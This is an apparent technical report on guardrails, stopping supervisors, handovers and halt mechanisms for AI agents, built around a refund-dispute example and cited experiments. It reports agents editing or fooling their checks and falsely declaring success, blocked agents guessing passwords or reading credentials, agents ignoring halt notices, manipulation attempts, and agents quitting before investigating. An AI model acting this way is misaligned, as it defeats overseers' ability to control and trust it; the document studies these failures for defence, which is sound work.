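AgentSpec allows an action unless a rule catches it, while LeanGuard denies it unless a permit covers it. Suppose the shop later gives its agent a tool for issuing store credit. The refund rule doesn't apply to the new tool, so under default allow the agent can issue unlimited credit until somebody notices. Under default deny, the tool doesn't work until somebody writes a permit for it.

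Default deny can greatly reduce success on ordinary tasks if the permits are too narrow. Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on a benchmark that mixes ordinary tasks with attempts to manipulate the agent, and gave the agent permission only to read. Successful manipulation through the user's own instructions fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely change data, success was almost the same without the guardrail (75.1%) as with it (75.3%).

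Default deny is hard to apply to coding agents because they do much of their work through shell commands, and a single command can do almost anything. In the same experiment, LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls because it could not determine what they would do, and almost half of them were shell commands.

#### How reversible the action is

A strict check on every look-up would slow the agent down for little benefit. JevAct checks a call only if it changes data or hands the customer to staff. In the dispute, the agent could read the order freely, but every refund would have to pass the check. Somebody has to decide in advance which tools need the check, and even a read-only look-up can do harm by revealing another customer's details.

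#### What happens when the check breaks

A guardrail that fails closed is harder to build than it sounds, because code can mistake an error for a passed check. For example, the refund rule requires that the shop has not already refunded the charge. If the refund history fails to load and the code treats it as empty, the check passes even though the shop may have already refunded the charge. LeanGuard therefore treats an error as different from "false" and blocks the call if any relevant check has an error. As a result, faults in the guardrail also stop legitimate work, as the 72 faults in the τ²-bench runs may have done.

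The designer must also decide what happens when the model is unsure. JevAct's model counts an answer as "no" only if it gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less, so doubtful calls go through. That is reasonable if most calls are sound and mistakes do little harm. For a large refund, the shop might prefer to block doubtful calls.

#### How much history the guardrail reads

OSGuard's guardrail receives only the instruction, the current screen and the proposed action. This keeps the input short but omits the record of the agent's earlier steps. Including the whole conversation can make the input too long for a model to check reliably. In JevAct's airline tasks, 41% of the inputs exceeded the length for which its smaller models had been validated, and one of those models missed more invalid calls when the input was long.

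Code can avoid this with a simple search of a structured event log for an earlier refund of the same charge. Yang's guardrail keeps such a log for each session and compares it with seven known dangerous sequences.

#### When to ask a person

An agent that asked before every action would lose most of its benefit, and people who see a long run of harmless requests may stop reading them. Wang, Poskitt and Sun give an example of a narrower rule, under which an agent may transfer money freely to verified family members but must ask before sending it to anyone else.

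When an action is hard to undo and the rule doesn't settle whether to allow it, the shop could ask staff to decide. A refund for a closed card meets both conditions. Staff can check that the new card belongs to the same customer, which the agent may be unable to do. In one of LeanGuard's policies, such approvals expire after ten minutes because the facts may change between the approval and the action.

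### What a check on single actions misses

The refund rule can fail when the agent issues more than one refund. Suppose both $40 entries settled and the agent refunds each one. Each refund goes to the original card, equals its charge, and is the first for that charge, so the rule allows both. The customer gets back $80, although the shop owed her only $40. To catch this, the rule must compare the order's total refunds with the overcharge.

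A guardrail that reads history can enforce such a limit only if somebody thought of it. Yang's detector has the same weakness, because its seven sequences cover only patterns Yang has already described.

A single permitted action can also be wrong. Of the 260 data-changing calls labelled for JevAct, 101 were incorrect. Of these, 42 passed every prepared question because the questions covered the airline's policy but not the customer's request. For example, an agent can follow the policy and still cancel the wrong one of a customer's two refundable bookings.

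A final answer without a tool call, such as the agent's guess that the second entry was a hold, never reaches the guardrail. In the manipulation experiment, 289 attempts still succeeded against LeanGuard with feedback. The guardrail allowed no calls that changed data in any of them, and no calls at all in 158. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a wrong bill amount or a false statement of company policy.

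AgentSpec has a trigger that fires when an agent finishes, so a builder could attach a rule to it. But a rule about permitted actions would have no action to check at that point. The rule would instead have to compare the agent's message with the evidence in the run record, which would make it a stopping supervisor.

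## Testing a control before relying on it

Before measuring how often a control fails, a builder has to decide what counts as a failure. Published studies use different standards, so their error rates often can't be compared.

### What counts as a wrong acceptance

Liu counts an accepted ending as wrong if its support is missing, even if the answer is true. Advani counts a claim of success as wrong if the environment ends in the wrong state, whatever the agent checked. By Advani's standard, a lucky guess counts as a success, and so does a run that breaks the rules but reaches the right state.

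The choice can change a control's score completely. Suppose the shop's agent proposes to stop 100 times, and a supervisor accepts exactly the proposals that the run record supports.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, so accepted | 60 | 10 |
| Unsupported, so refused | 15 | 15 |

This supervisor makes no errors by Liu's standard, but by Advani's it accepts 10 of the 25 incorrect endings (40%) and refuses 15 of the 75 correct ones (20%).

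### Why one error rate is not enough

Bhardwaj and colleagues define α as the share of defective work that a check accepts and β as the share of good work that it rejects. A supervisor that never lets an agent stop, or a guardrail that blocks every action, has a perfect α of zero, so the problem is visible only in its β of 100%. Overall accuracy can hide the opposite fault. If 95 of every 100 refunds are permitted, a guardrail that allows everything is right 95% of the time, even though it blocks none of the five forbidden refunds.

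Builders may also find false rejects harder to anticipate than false accepts. Bhardwaj and colleagues found six faults by reading their own checks and trying them on handmade examples. The documentation mentioned three of the four false accepts but neither of the two false rejects. One check, for example, rejected lists of software dependencies because of spacing that was actually valid. Six faults are too few to estimate a rate, but the researchers plausibly suggest that people who write a check think about the bad work it should catch rather than the good work it might reject.

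### A check that the worker cannot change

The harness in that study runs each task as a "bounded loop" with three parts:

- A worker, the agent that attempts the task.
- A check, a separate program that reads the work but not the agent's account of it. The worker may not change the check's code or reference data.
- A budget, which limits the number of attempts and ends the run early if several in a row make no progress.

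After each attempt, the harness ends the run if any protected file has changed. Otherwise it runs the check. A pass ends the run as DONE, and a rejection sends the worker back to try again while any budget remains. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that no run can end as DONE without a passing verdict on record. They also tried workers that edited the check, planted a file that changed which tests would run, or declared success without doing anything, and none of them reached DONE.

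When several loops form a chain, a late failure can reopen an earlier loop and restore its attempts. If each loop had its own limit on repairs, two loops could keep reopening each other forever. The harness therefore sets a single repair limit, R, for the whole run, which caps the total number of attempts at (R + 1) times the sum of the loops' own attempt limits. For example, three loops with five attempts each and two repair rounds can make at most 45 attempts.

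None of this shows that a passing verdict is right. To find that out, the researchers had to measure the checks.

### Test cases made by damaging good work

The project's catalogue contains 69 loops for tasks such as reconciling accounts, checking legal citations and repairing code. The researchers built their main set of test cases from 57 of them:

1. They started with finished work that the check had accepted.
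2. A program made harmful edits, which emptied a file, filled it with blanks or replaced it with filler text. It also made harmless edits that left the work sound.
3. The type of edit fixed the label, "defective" or "good", before any check ran.

The program had no access to the checks, and an automated test enforced this. To produce subtler damage, the researchers also showed five AI agents the purpose of a task but not its check. The agents wrote 38 edits that followed the wording of a requirement while defeating its purpose. One edit kept the heading of a required contract clause but negated the obligation underneath.

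If the labels are not fixed in advance, a tester who sees a check accept a damaged file might decide that the damage was harmless and drop the case. Dropping every such case would make the measured false-accept rate zero for any check.

The tests exposed 47 faults in checks that had passed review and shipped. The researchers repaired the checks and ran the cases again. They then tested the repaired checks, without further changes, on a new kind of damage that kept the structure of the work but removed its content. It left headings with no text beneath them, required fields with no values, and program functions that did nothing.

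| | Original damage, after repairs | New damage, same checks |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged cases accepted | 0 of 209 | 14 of 60 (23.3%) |
| 95% interval | 0% to 1.8% | 14.4% to 35.4% |
| Good cases refused | 0 of 62 | 0 of 35 |
| 95% interval | 0% to 5.8% | 0% to 9.9% |

When a check makes no errors in n cases, the upper limit in the table is 3.84/(n + 3.84). For 209 cases this gives 1.8%, but the formula treats the cases as independent. The program produced 171 of the cases, three for each of the 57 loops, and all three kinds of edit destroyed the whole file. If each loop counted as one case, the limit for these 171 cases would be 6.3%.

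The checks were the same in both columns, so the difference must come from the damage. The zero means only that the repaired checks caught the faults that had guided the repairs, and they could still miss others. For example, the researchers had found that a check on operating manuals accepted headings with nothing beneath them. They fixed that check but not three similar ones, which still accepted documents such as a data-processing agreement with empty clauses. The original edits could not expose this flaw because they deleted the headings too.

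The researchers chose the damage, so the figure of 23.3% is not an estimate for ordinary use either. The checks at first accepted 21 of 67 damaged cases (31%). The researchers then reread those 21 and removed seven whose edits had not broken the requirement, which left 14 of 60 (23.3%). In one of the seven, the requirement was that tests contain no fixed delays, and the edit had removed the delays by deleting the tests' contents. The researchers report no similar review of the 46 rejected cases, so the review could only lower the rate.

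Bhardwaj and colleagues measured their own checks on tasks they chose, with edits they mostly designed, so their rates are little guide to how well anyone else's checks work. Their method is more useful to other builders, who can use it to test their own checks.

### Checks that pass when nothing is there

In one of the loops, an agent had to repair a set of accounts. The check required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty file meets both conditions, so the easiest way to pass was to delete all the transactions. The instructions forbade deleting rows, but the check did not test whether any were missing.

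Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check vacuous when it passes because the thing it should examine is absent. Reading the code line by line rarely reveals the problem, because each condition is reasonable. The check itself can also cause the absence. For example, a check for invented legal citations searched only for citations to a list of known case reporters, the published series in which court decisions appear. It never examined citations to other reporters, and it passed a document that cited an invented case.

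The paper attributes all 47 faults in the shipped checks to vacuity, but by its own breakdown, at most 34 were checks that passed when they should not have. Of these, 20 accepted defective work and 14 still did so after a partial repair. Of the other 13, two refused good work and 11 reported an inability to judge when the work was bad.

Security tests can have the same defect. One test in the harness's test suite checked that no tool accepted a file path. It still passed when the researchers prevented every tool from loading, because there were no tools to examine.

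To fix this, a check should confirm that the items exist before testing their properties. The accounts check now holds a list of the original transactions and fails if any is missing. In the disputed-charge case, the condition "no entry is an unresolved hold" is true of an empty list, so the supervisor should also require both $40 entries to be present.

### Checks answered by the party being checked

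Requiring a control to exist doesn't help if the control supplies its own verdict. The harness records which check approved each attempt so that an auditor can trace the decision. It used to read this label from the check itself, so one check could be recorded as another. The log was tamper-evident, but that could only reveal changes made to a label after it was recorded, not whether the label was false to begin with.

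Bhardwaj and colleagues call this self-attestation. In another case, an installer test replaced the real computer with a stand-in that always reported success, while many real systems refused the installation. A shop that tests its refund agent against a simulated payment processor can make the same mistake if the simulation never declines a refund or times out.

The researchers found three such defects by having two AI coding tools audit the code. The damaged test cases could not have revealed them, because those cases alter the worker's files and the defects were in the surrounding software. The fix is to take the answer from a source the party under test cannot control. The harness now takes the label from its own record of which check it started. Similarly, LeanGuard requires the customer's consent to be on record.

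### How retries add up

An error rate for single verdicts understates the risk when the agent can try again. Suppose an agent submits bad work k times. The check refuses each attempt with probability 1 − α, so if its errors are independent, it refuses all k with probability (1 − α)^k. The probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − α)^k.

For five attempts, this is about 9% when α is 1.8% and about 73% when α is 23.3%. The same formula applies to a guardrail when an agent keeps rewording a forbidden call.

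The errors may well be dependent across attempts. If the agent leaves the same clause empty five times, a fixed check will accept all five versions or none, so the retries add no risk. At the other extreme, each attempt has a different flaw and the check misses at most one of them in any run, so the probabilities of a miss add up, to a maximum of 100%.

| Five bad attempts | α = 1.8% | α = 23.3% |
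|---|---|---|
| Check accepts all or none | 1.8% | 23.3% |
| Errors are independent | 8.7% | 73.5% |
| Check never misses more than one | 9.0% | 100% |

These figures assume that α stays the same from one attempt to the next. It could rise, because the agent can learn something from each refusal about what the check accepts. If α rose from 1.8% to 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% over five attempts, the probability that at least one attempt gets through would be 43%, even if the errors were independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues expect α to rise but haven't measured it.

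Real agents also produce good work some of the time. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for an agent that retries until the check accepts its work. If attempts are independent, the probability that the accepted work is wrong is b/s, where b is the chance that an attempt is both wrong and accepted, and s is the chance that an attempt is accepted. The agent needs 1/s attempts on average. The table applies the formula to a check that never rejects good work.

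| Chance that an attempt is good | Accepted work that is bad, α = 1.8% | Accepted work that is bad, α = 23.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 13.9% | 67.7% |

The same check therefore lets through more bad work when the task is hard. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this with two older models on programming problems, where some wrong programs pass the available tests (false positives). The models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, and false positives became more common among the hard problems that remained. When the researchers applied a penalty for each false positive, extra attempts soon gained little and could make the overall result worse.

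A harness can also retry the check instead of the work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if a check sometimes passes by accident, rerunning it until it passes selects for accidental passes. It accepts a rerun after a fault in the surrounding system, provided the record shows that the work and the check were the same each time. The record should also keep every attempt, and a check that cannot be shown to have run should count as "indeterminate" rather than as a failure of the work.

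### A test procedure for both controls

A builder can test a supervisor and a guardrail in much the same way:

1. Write down the standard. For a supervisor, decide whether a false accept means missing evidence or a wrong result. For a guardrail, list the rules about actions.
2. Collect clean cases that the control should allow, and damage copies of them in known ways. Label every case before the control runs.
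3. Hold some cases back from whoever adjusts the control. After a repair, the cases that prompted it can show whether the fault has returned, but no longer how well the control handles new ones.
4. Freeze the control and ask someone who has not seen its rules to invent new types of fault. Record the results before repairing anything.
5. Remove evidence that the decision needs and, as in Bi and colleagues' test, compare the verdict with the one on a copy that has lost something else.
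6. Run whole tasks with the number of retries that the agent will have in use, and compare the cost per run with and without the control.

In the disputed-charge case, the shop could start with these:

| Case | Stopping supervisor | Action guardrail | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The agent reports a double charge, and the record shows two settled charges for one order | A $40 refund to the card that paid | Allow |
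| Damaged | The agent reports "settled" where the record shows a hold | A $40 refund to another card | Refuse |
| New type of fault | Both entries settled, but for different orders | A refund of each charge, when the shop owes only one | Refuse |
| Evidence removed | The status of the second entry is missing | The refund history fails to load | Refuse, or ask staff |

The number of cases limits what the shop can claim. By the formula for zero errors, the shop would need 73 damaged cases without a false accept to put the upper limit on its false-accept rate at 5%, and about 380 to put it at 1%. Slight variations on one fault don't count as separate cases.

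The shop should also count cases that produce no verdict. In one round of Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests, the checks marked 84 of 233 cases as impossible to judge. The false-accept rate excluded those cases and looked perfect. Earlier, a fault in the test program had left out 24 loops without listing them as excluded.

Another useful test is to switch the control off and see whether anything fails. All 69 loops had a time limit, but the harness checked it only between attempts, so a loop limited to 120 seconds ran for over 300. The tests missed this because their demonstration worker took only 0.4 seconds per attempt. Once the harness enforced the limits, most turned out to be far too short. In 65 loops, the limit was 60 seconds for ten attempts, but a real agent typically took 48 seconds for one.

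Testing a control on whole runs shows what its refusals achieve. In Liu's second study, 66 runs began with some evidence missing. The agent recovered in 18 of them under his supervisor and in 19 under the model that read the full record. The two controls did about equally well on this measure, but the model also refused many sound endings. A test should therefore also count the extra turns, tokens and waiting time per run, as well as the staff time spent on runs that the control wrongly refused.

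The shop should repeat the tests whenever its tools or data change, because a check can stop working without anyone editing it. If the processor starts to label holds "pending", a rule that blocks closing a case while any entry is marked "hold" will still run without an error but will never block anything.

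## Running both controls, and letting a blocked agent stop

A guardrail and a supervisor that each pass their own tests can still leave an agent unable to finish its task or stop. Suppose the shop's task contract counts a disputed charge as complete only when the customer has her money back, and the supervisor can answer only "complete" or "continue". Both $40 entries have settled, but the customer has closed the card she paid with. The guardrail correctly blocks a refund to her new card. The agent reports that it cannot issue the refund, but the supervisor finds no refund in the run record and answers "continue", so the agent must keep working on a task that the guardrail prevents it from finishing.

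This trap is inferred from how the two controls work. The experiments on supervisors and guardrails described so far could not show it because they tested one control at a time. The inference assumes that a blocked agent keeps trying and that some of what it tries is harmful. An experiment with blocked coding agents tests both assumptions.

### What blocked agents do

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, took 102 solvable software repairs and broke the environment in which the agent had to make them. Their benchmark, ImpasseBench, uses twelve blockers of four kinds:

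- Six lasting barriers, such as source files that the agent may not change. Only someone with more access can remove them.
- Three limits on testing, such as unreadable test files. The agent can still repair the code, but it cannot verify the repair.
- Two temporary faults, which clear after one or two failed calls.
- One mismatch, in which the reported bug is already gone.

An agent fails on the temporary faults if it gives up at the first error, and on the lasting barriers if it never gives up. The researchers ran eight models with a limit of 80 steps, for 19,371 runs in all. In about half the runs, the agent had a tool for handing the task to a person. In the other half, it could still end honestly by marking its work as unverified and giving the reason.

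Rules written in advance define when an agent has seen enough to know that it needs help. For protected source files, the run record must show a refused edit and either the files' owner or a refused attempt to change their permissions. For a lost connection, it must show three failures in a row, because a temporary fault clears after two. Meeting these rules doesn't prove that every other option has failed.

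Under the lasting barriers, agents without the handover tool gathered this evidence in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made 38.9 more tool calls on average. Only 20.3% of runs ended within ten steps of the evidence, and 34.0% used up the whole budget. (The last three figures cover the tasks on which agents found the evidence both with and without the tool. Across all runs under lasting barriers, 33.5% used up the budget.)

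ImpasseBench doesn't reproduce the trap exactly. Its barriers are faults in the environment, whereas a guardrail's denial can include the rule that the agent broke, which might lead the agent to stop sooner. But these agents kept going even though the harness would have let them stop, and a supervisor that answers "continue" would remove that option.

### Unsafe requests after the evidence is in

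In 3.89% of those runs, the agent attempted an action that the researchers class as unsafe, such as guessing passwords, reading protected credentials, or replacing the code under test with a substitute. The figure includes attempts that the environment refused, so it doesn't measure the damage agents did.

Every unsafe request came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. This timing is only weak evidence that persistence caused them, because most of each run came after that point anyway. Runs in which the agent could finish its task are a better comparison. The detector found no unsafe requests in the 816 runs without a blocker or in the 1,632 with a temporary fault. These runs also lacked the handover tool.

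How long an agent persists doesn't explain the differences between models, though. GPT-5.6 Sol made 11 further calls on average and never used up its budget, yet 4.1% of its runs contained an unsafe request. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 66 further calls, and 0.6% of its runs contained one. A tighter budget would therefore save money but wouldn't reliably prevent unsafe requests, so the guardrail is still necessary.

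### Giving the agent a way to hand over

The handover tool ends the run and files a structured report. Agents had instructions to use it for lasting problems they could not fix from inside their environment. With the tool, the share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with an unsafe request after the evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. Agents still made 17.5 further calls on average, down from 38.9. Shorter runs leave fewer chances for an unsafe request, so the drop in unsafe requests doesn't show that agents chose their actions more carefully.

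The table gives each model's results under lasting barriers, with 543 runs in each setting. Arrows show the change from the basic tools to the version with the handover tool.

| Model | Runs cut off at a limit | Runs with an unsafe request | Runs handed over, with the tool | Reports rated sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% → 0% | 0.4% → 0% | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% → 0% | 4.1% → 0% | 90.8% | 87.4% |
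| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% → 0.5% | 4.2% → 0% | 93.7% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% → 12.2% | 18.0% → 4.4% | 82.0% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% → 13.8% | 3.3% → 0% | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% → 25.8% | 0.6% → 0.9% | 68.9% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 49.4% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 19.7% | 86.9% |

The tool helped most where agents had been running until they ran out of budget. The two Qwen models already tended to end their runs early by reporting unverified work, and the smaller one mostly ignored the tool. Agents also rarely used it when a software package was missing, filing only two reports in those runs, perhaps because a missing package looks like something they can work around.

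The tool also caused some early handovers. One temporary fault rejects two calls and then clears. In 10 of the 816 runs with both this fault and the tool, the agent handed over before changing any code, and all ten failed the repair tests. Nine of the ten came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. Terra handed over in 9 of the 15 runs where the file editor failed first and in none of the 87 where the shell failed first. The agent's earlier choices determined which tool failed first, so the editor may not be the cause. Across all models, success on tasks without a blocker barely changed (60.8% without the tool and 61.3% with it).

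#### The option and the instruction

Chen and colleagues added the tool and its instructions together, so their study can't show which one produced the results. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested an option to quit with and without instructions on when to use it. They ran 12 models on 144 scenarios in which a harmless request leaves out something important, such as which of several people should get access to a house. Language models simulated the tools and scored each run for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

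| Prompt | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| The agent must quit if it cannot rule out harm or needs more information | +0.40 | −0.03 |

On average, the option alone gave less than half the gain. The effect varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit in 72% of scenarios under the stricter prompt, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. Llama 3.1 8B never quit. GPT-5, which started with the best scores, quit in 12% and gained 0.33.

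The small average loss of helpfulness is limited reassurance, because most models scored only about 1 out of 3 before the change and had little to lose. GPT-4o still lost 0.31. The scenarios were all chosen for their risks, so the study doesn't show how often the stricter prompt would make agents abandon ordinary work. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and Qwen3-32B, which scored every run, was also one of the models tested.

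#### A reminder from the harness

Chen and colleagues added a monitor to the harness for Qwen3-Coder 30B, which rarely used the handover tool. The monitor is ordinary code that checks the tool results for a pattern, such as a refused edit, a protected file and a refused change of permissions, all on the same path. When the pattern is complete, the harness reminds the agent to consider what it can still do and offers a report template with the errors and attempts already filled in, but the agent is free to continue.

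The test of the monitor used 102 new tasks, each with five lasting barriers. After a handover, a script removed the barrier and the agent resumed with its remaining steps.

| Outcome, of 510 runs | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Agent handed over | 83 | 217 |
| Repair succeeded in the end | 39 | 111 |

The gain came from barriers that the monitor could recognise. When the agent could not write to the source files, handovers rose from 4 to 79 out of 102. When the whole connection failed, handovers did not increase (62 to 59), because the monitor sends no reminder for a fault that might still clear. The script also fixed every barrier immediately, whereas a real person might take hours or decide that the agent should not have access.

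A harness with a guardrail could do this more easily, because it issued the denials and can match each one to the rule it enforced. It could offer the handover after, say, two denials under the same rule, even if the agent reworded the call between them. Nobody has tested that number. The feedback with each denial would also need to indicate whether a permitted alternative exists.

### What a handover report should contain

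A handover helps only if the next person can act on it. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 reports from the runs under lasting barriers. It rated 74.1% as sufficient to act on and the rest as partly sufficient. Nearly all the reports fully described the blocker, the help needed and the condition for resuming. But 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had finished, what remained and what it had verified. Of the reports rated partly sufficient, 97.3% had this gap.

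These ratings measure how informative a report is, not whether it is true. The judge saw only the task and the report, and no person checked its ratings. It also gave its highest ratings to Terra's reports, although it did not know which model had written them.

The monitor experiment used a stricter test, counting a handover only if the agent had reached a supported diagnosis, left no useful permitted work undone, and filed a complete report whose quoted errors and claimed attempts matched the record. None of the 83 handovers without reminders met this standard, compared with 108 of the 217 with reminders. The template probably helped, since it supplied the errors and attempts, but the experiment didn't separate its effect from the reminder's.

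A supervisor should therefore check a handover report against the run record, just as it checks a claim of completion. In the disputed-charge case, an adequate report would read like this:

- Blocker: the customer has closed the card that paid, and the guardrail refused a refund to her new card.
- Evidence: the processor reports two settled charges of $40 for one order priced at $40.
- Progress: the double charge is confirmed. No refund has gone out, and nobody has checked who owns the new card.
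- Request: check the new card's owner, then approve one refund of $40 to it or choose another way to pay her.
- Resume when: the approval is on record, or staff have paid her.

The harness can fill in much of this from its own records, including the denial and the list of refunds, so the agent cannot omit or misstate those parts.

### Investigating before declining to act

If handing over a case is easy, an agent may do it before looking into the case. The stricter prompt in Bonagiri and colleagues' study even instructs the agent to quit when it needs more information. This is sensible when the agent can't get the information, but in the dispute it could ask the processor.

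Lin and colleagues treat such an early exit as a failure. In 175 of the 656 cases in their benchmark, SafeActBench, the right outcome is to take no action, but the agent passes only if it first completes the look-ups that show why. An agent that refuses a refund without checking the second entry therefore fails, even if that entry is a hold. Depending on the model and harness, agents stopped before finishing the look-ups in 21.7% to 62.9% of these cases. Lin and colleagues place *Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026), which examines whether agents know when to stop instead of acting, among earlier work on seeking help and abstaining. They say they add a requirement that the agent gather evidence about the specific action, even when it decides against it.

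Making an agent more cautious can replace one kind of error with another. When GLM-5.2 moved from one harness to another, failures from acting too early fell from 66% to 29% of single-action cases, but failures from not acting at all rose from 1% to 37%, so its overall failure rate hardly changed.

Early exits were much rarer in ImpasseBench, where agents facing lasting barriers stopped without enough evidence in 1.34% of runs without the tool and 0.85% with it. A coding agent runs into a refused edit whether or not it investigates, but a customer-service agent has to decide to look up a charge. Early handovers are therefore probably a greater risk in work like the shop's.

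The supervisor needs a third answer besides "complete" and "continue", which accepts a handover when the record shows three things:

1. A denial, a fault or a missing record prevents completion.
2. The agent has tried the permitted alternatives that the contract lists, or they clearly don't apply.
3. The record supports the claims in the report.

If the agent has skipped an available look-up, the supervisor returns "continue" and the name of that look-up. The supervisor needs a limit on these refusals, because its list may contain a look-up that never works. After two or three refusals, the harness can accept the handover and mark the report as unchecked, so that staff know not to rely on it.

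### When the last action is also the ending

So far the supervisor has judged messages and reports, which have no effect until someone reads them. In SafeActBench's 131 single-action cases, the run ends as soon as the agent acts, so a supervisor that waited for a closing message would be too late to prevent the action.

In Lin and colleagues' refund example, the agent has to show that charge C2 is a duplicate, but it looks up charge C1 instead, finds matching values and refunds C2. A guardrail with the shop's three refund rules would still allow the refund, because none of those rules requires the agent to show that the charge is a duplicate.

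The harness therefore holds the refund until both controls permit it. A "continue" from the supervisor at this point means that the agent should gather the missing evidence, and does not authorize the refund.

The harness can't identify the last action in advance, so the builder has to list the irreversible actions and require both checks for each. If a guardrail's rules can refer to earlier look-ups, it can also do the evidence check, so that one program runs both. The builder still has to write and test the two checks separately, because a refund can pass either one and fail the other.

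Telling the agent to be careful is a poor substitute. In 43 of the single-action cases, the researchers made a decisive record unavailable. Three models still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the runs they completed. In nearly all of those runs, the agent had queried the tool that should have returned the record. A system warning that missing evidence does not mean an action is safe made no clear difference for any of the three models.

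The closing message still needs checking after the action has run. If the refund tool times out, the record supports "I requested a refund" but not "I have refunded $40".

### Halts ordered from outside

A person may want to stop a run that both controls would allow to continue, for example because the shop has discovered a fault in its payment system. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* compares asking an agent to halt with making the harness stop it. Six models worked on a simulated task in which a halt notice appeared in a tool's output. When the agents decided whether to stop, they did so in 28 of 120 trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its trials, and the other five models stopped in 8 of 100. When the harness detected the notice and ended the loop, all 120 runs stopped.

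The 120 out of 120 result is guaranteed by design, because the agent gets no further turn once the code detects the notice. It does show that the code worked with six models' tool calls. The code also stopped none of the 60 runs without a notice. The 28 out of 120 result is the finding about the models' behaviour, and those models are no longer the newest.

The paper's server health-check experiment, described earlier, shows that an agent can notice a halt without obeying it. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never mentioned a halt that appeared in a command's output. When the same text arrived as a message in the conversation, they mentioned it in all 20 trials, but only after finishing the remaining commands. Neither model stopped in any of the 40 trials. In a later run of the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials. An agent's acknowledgement of a halt is not evidence that it has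 stopped, so staff should check the commands it ran afterwards.

If code obeys any halt notice in a tool's output, anyone who can write text that the agent reads could stop its work. The shop should send halts directly to the harness, through a channel that neither customers nor web pages can reach.

Stopping the loop may also fail to stop a tool that is already running. When Joshi interrupted his own harness during a 30-second command, the harness immediately recorded the command as aborted, but in all three trials the command finished and took effect. A refund request that has already reached the processor could go through in the same way, so the harness should record its outcome as unknown and have somebody check.

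A halt must also cancel pending approvals. If staff click "allow" on a refund after someone has halted the run, the refund should not go out. Joshi lists approval after a halt among the cases that break a stop. In another case he lists, the harness reports the halt to the model as a person's denial of the action, and the model may then treat a temporary halt as a permanent rule.

### Which control should win

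When the controls disagree, the harness needs a fixed order. The following one puts the broadest power to stop first and gives no control the power to cancel a refusal above it:

1. A halt from outside. Once the harness accepts it, no new tool call or model request starts.
2. The guardrail. A forbidden action stays forbidden, however much budget remains and whatever the supervisor wants.
3. The budget. When it runs out, ordinary work ends even if the supervisor would answer "continue".
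4. The supervisor. It rules on the ending that the agent proposes, within the limits set by the other three.

The halt comes first because it can be based on something missing from the rules and the run record, such as the fault in the payment system. The supervisor comes last because "continue" is the only one of the four decisions that makes the agent do more. If the supervisor could override a denial, an incomplete contract could lead to a forbidden refund. If it could extend the budget, a contract that nobody can satisfy would keep the agent running forever.

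The guardrail and the budget seldom conflict directly, since both prevent actions. Their order matters when the budget is nearly used up and the agent tries to finish the task. With one step left, it might try to close the case with a refund it hasn't checked, and the rules should still apply to that refund.

Joshi doesn't rank these four controls, but his rules for permissions suggest the same order. Refusals should come before the agent's operating mode, any hook, any automatic checker and any request for approval, and no later layer should turn a refusal into permission. The first rule failed when he tested it in his own harness, so a builder should test the order by making the controls disagree on purpose. For example, the guardrail could deny an action that the supervisor requires, or a halt could arrive while a refund awaits approval.

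A halt can leave work half done, with the refund issued but the order not updated. The halt notice in the experiment asked agents to stop at once, but the standard behind it lets an agent complete the smallest step that leaves things safe. Letting the harness run a cleanup prepared in advance is safer, because an agent left to choose its own cleanup could decide that it means finishing the task. A person who orders an emergency halt should be able to block the prepared cleanup too.

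A strict budget can also cut off a run just before the agent hands over. The runs that reached the limit in ImpasseBench ended without a final report, so staff would have had to read the whole record. The harness can avoid this by reserving the last few steps for the handover. In an 80-step run, it could disable ordinary tools after step 75. The record should still state that the run ended because its budget ran out.

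There must also be at least one ending that neither control can block. A guardrail may reasonably check that a handover report goes to the right staff and contains no other customer's data. If that check fails and the supervisor refuses every other ending, the agent again has no way to stop. The harness can always close the run as unresolved and alert staff, because this makes no claim about the charge and moves no money.

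### Choices for each control

The table shows one reasonable design for an agent that can move money. Most rows would change for an agent that only reads data, where wrongly blocking a look-up does more harm than good.

| Choice | Action guardrail | Stopping supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | Before every call that changes data or hands the task over | When the agent proposes an ending, and before any irreversible action |
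| What it reads | The exact call, current data from the shop's systems, and earlier actions | The task contract, the evidence ledger, and the proposed ending or action |
| What fixed rules decide | Card, amount, earlier refunds, approvals | Required facts, sources, calculations |
| What a model may add | Further refusals or questions to staff | Further refusals, with the missing evidence named |
| Possible answers | Allow, deny with a reason, ask a person | Complete, continue with a reason, accept a handover |
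| If no rule covers the case | Deny | Hand over |
| If the control breaks down | Block the action | Hold irreversible actions, and hand over marked as unchecked |
| After repeated refusals | Keep refusing, and offer a handover | Accept a handover marked as unchecked |
| Who can make an exception | Authorised staff, for one exact call | Staff, who take over the decision to close the case |
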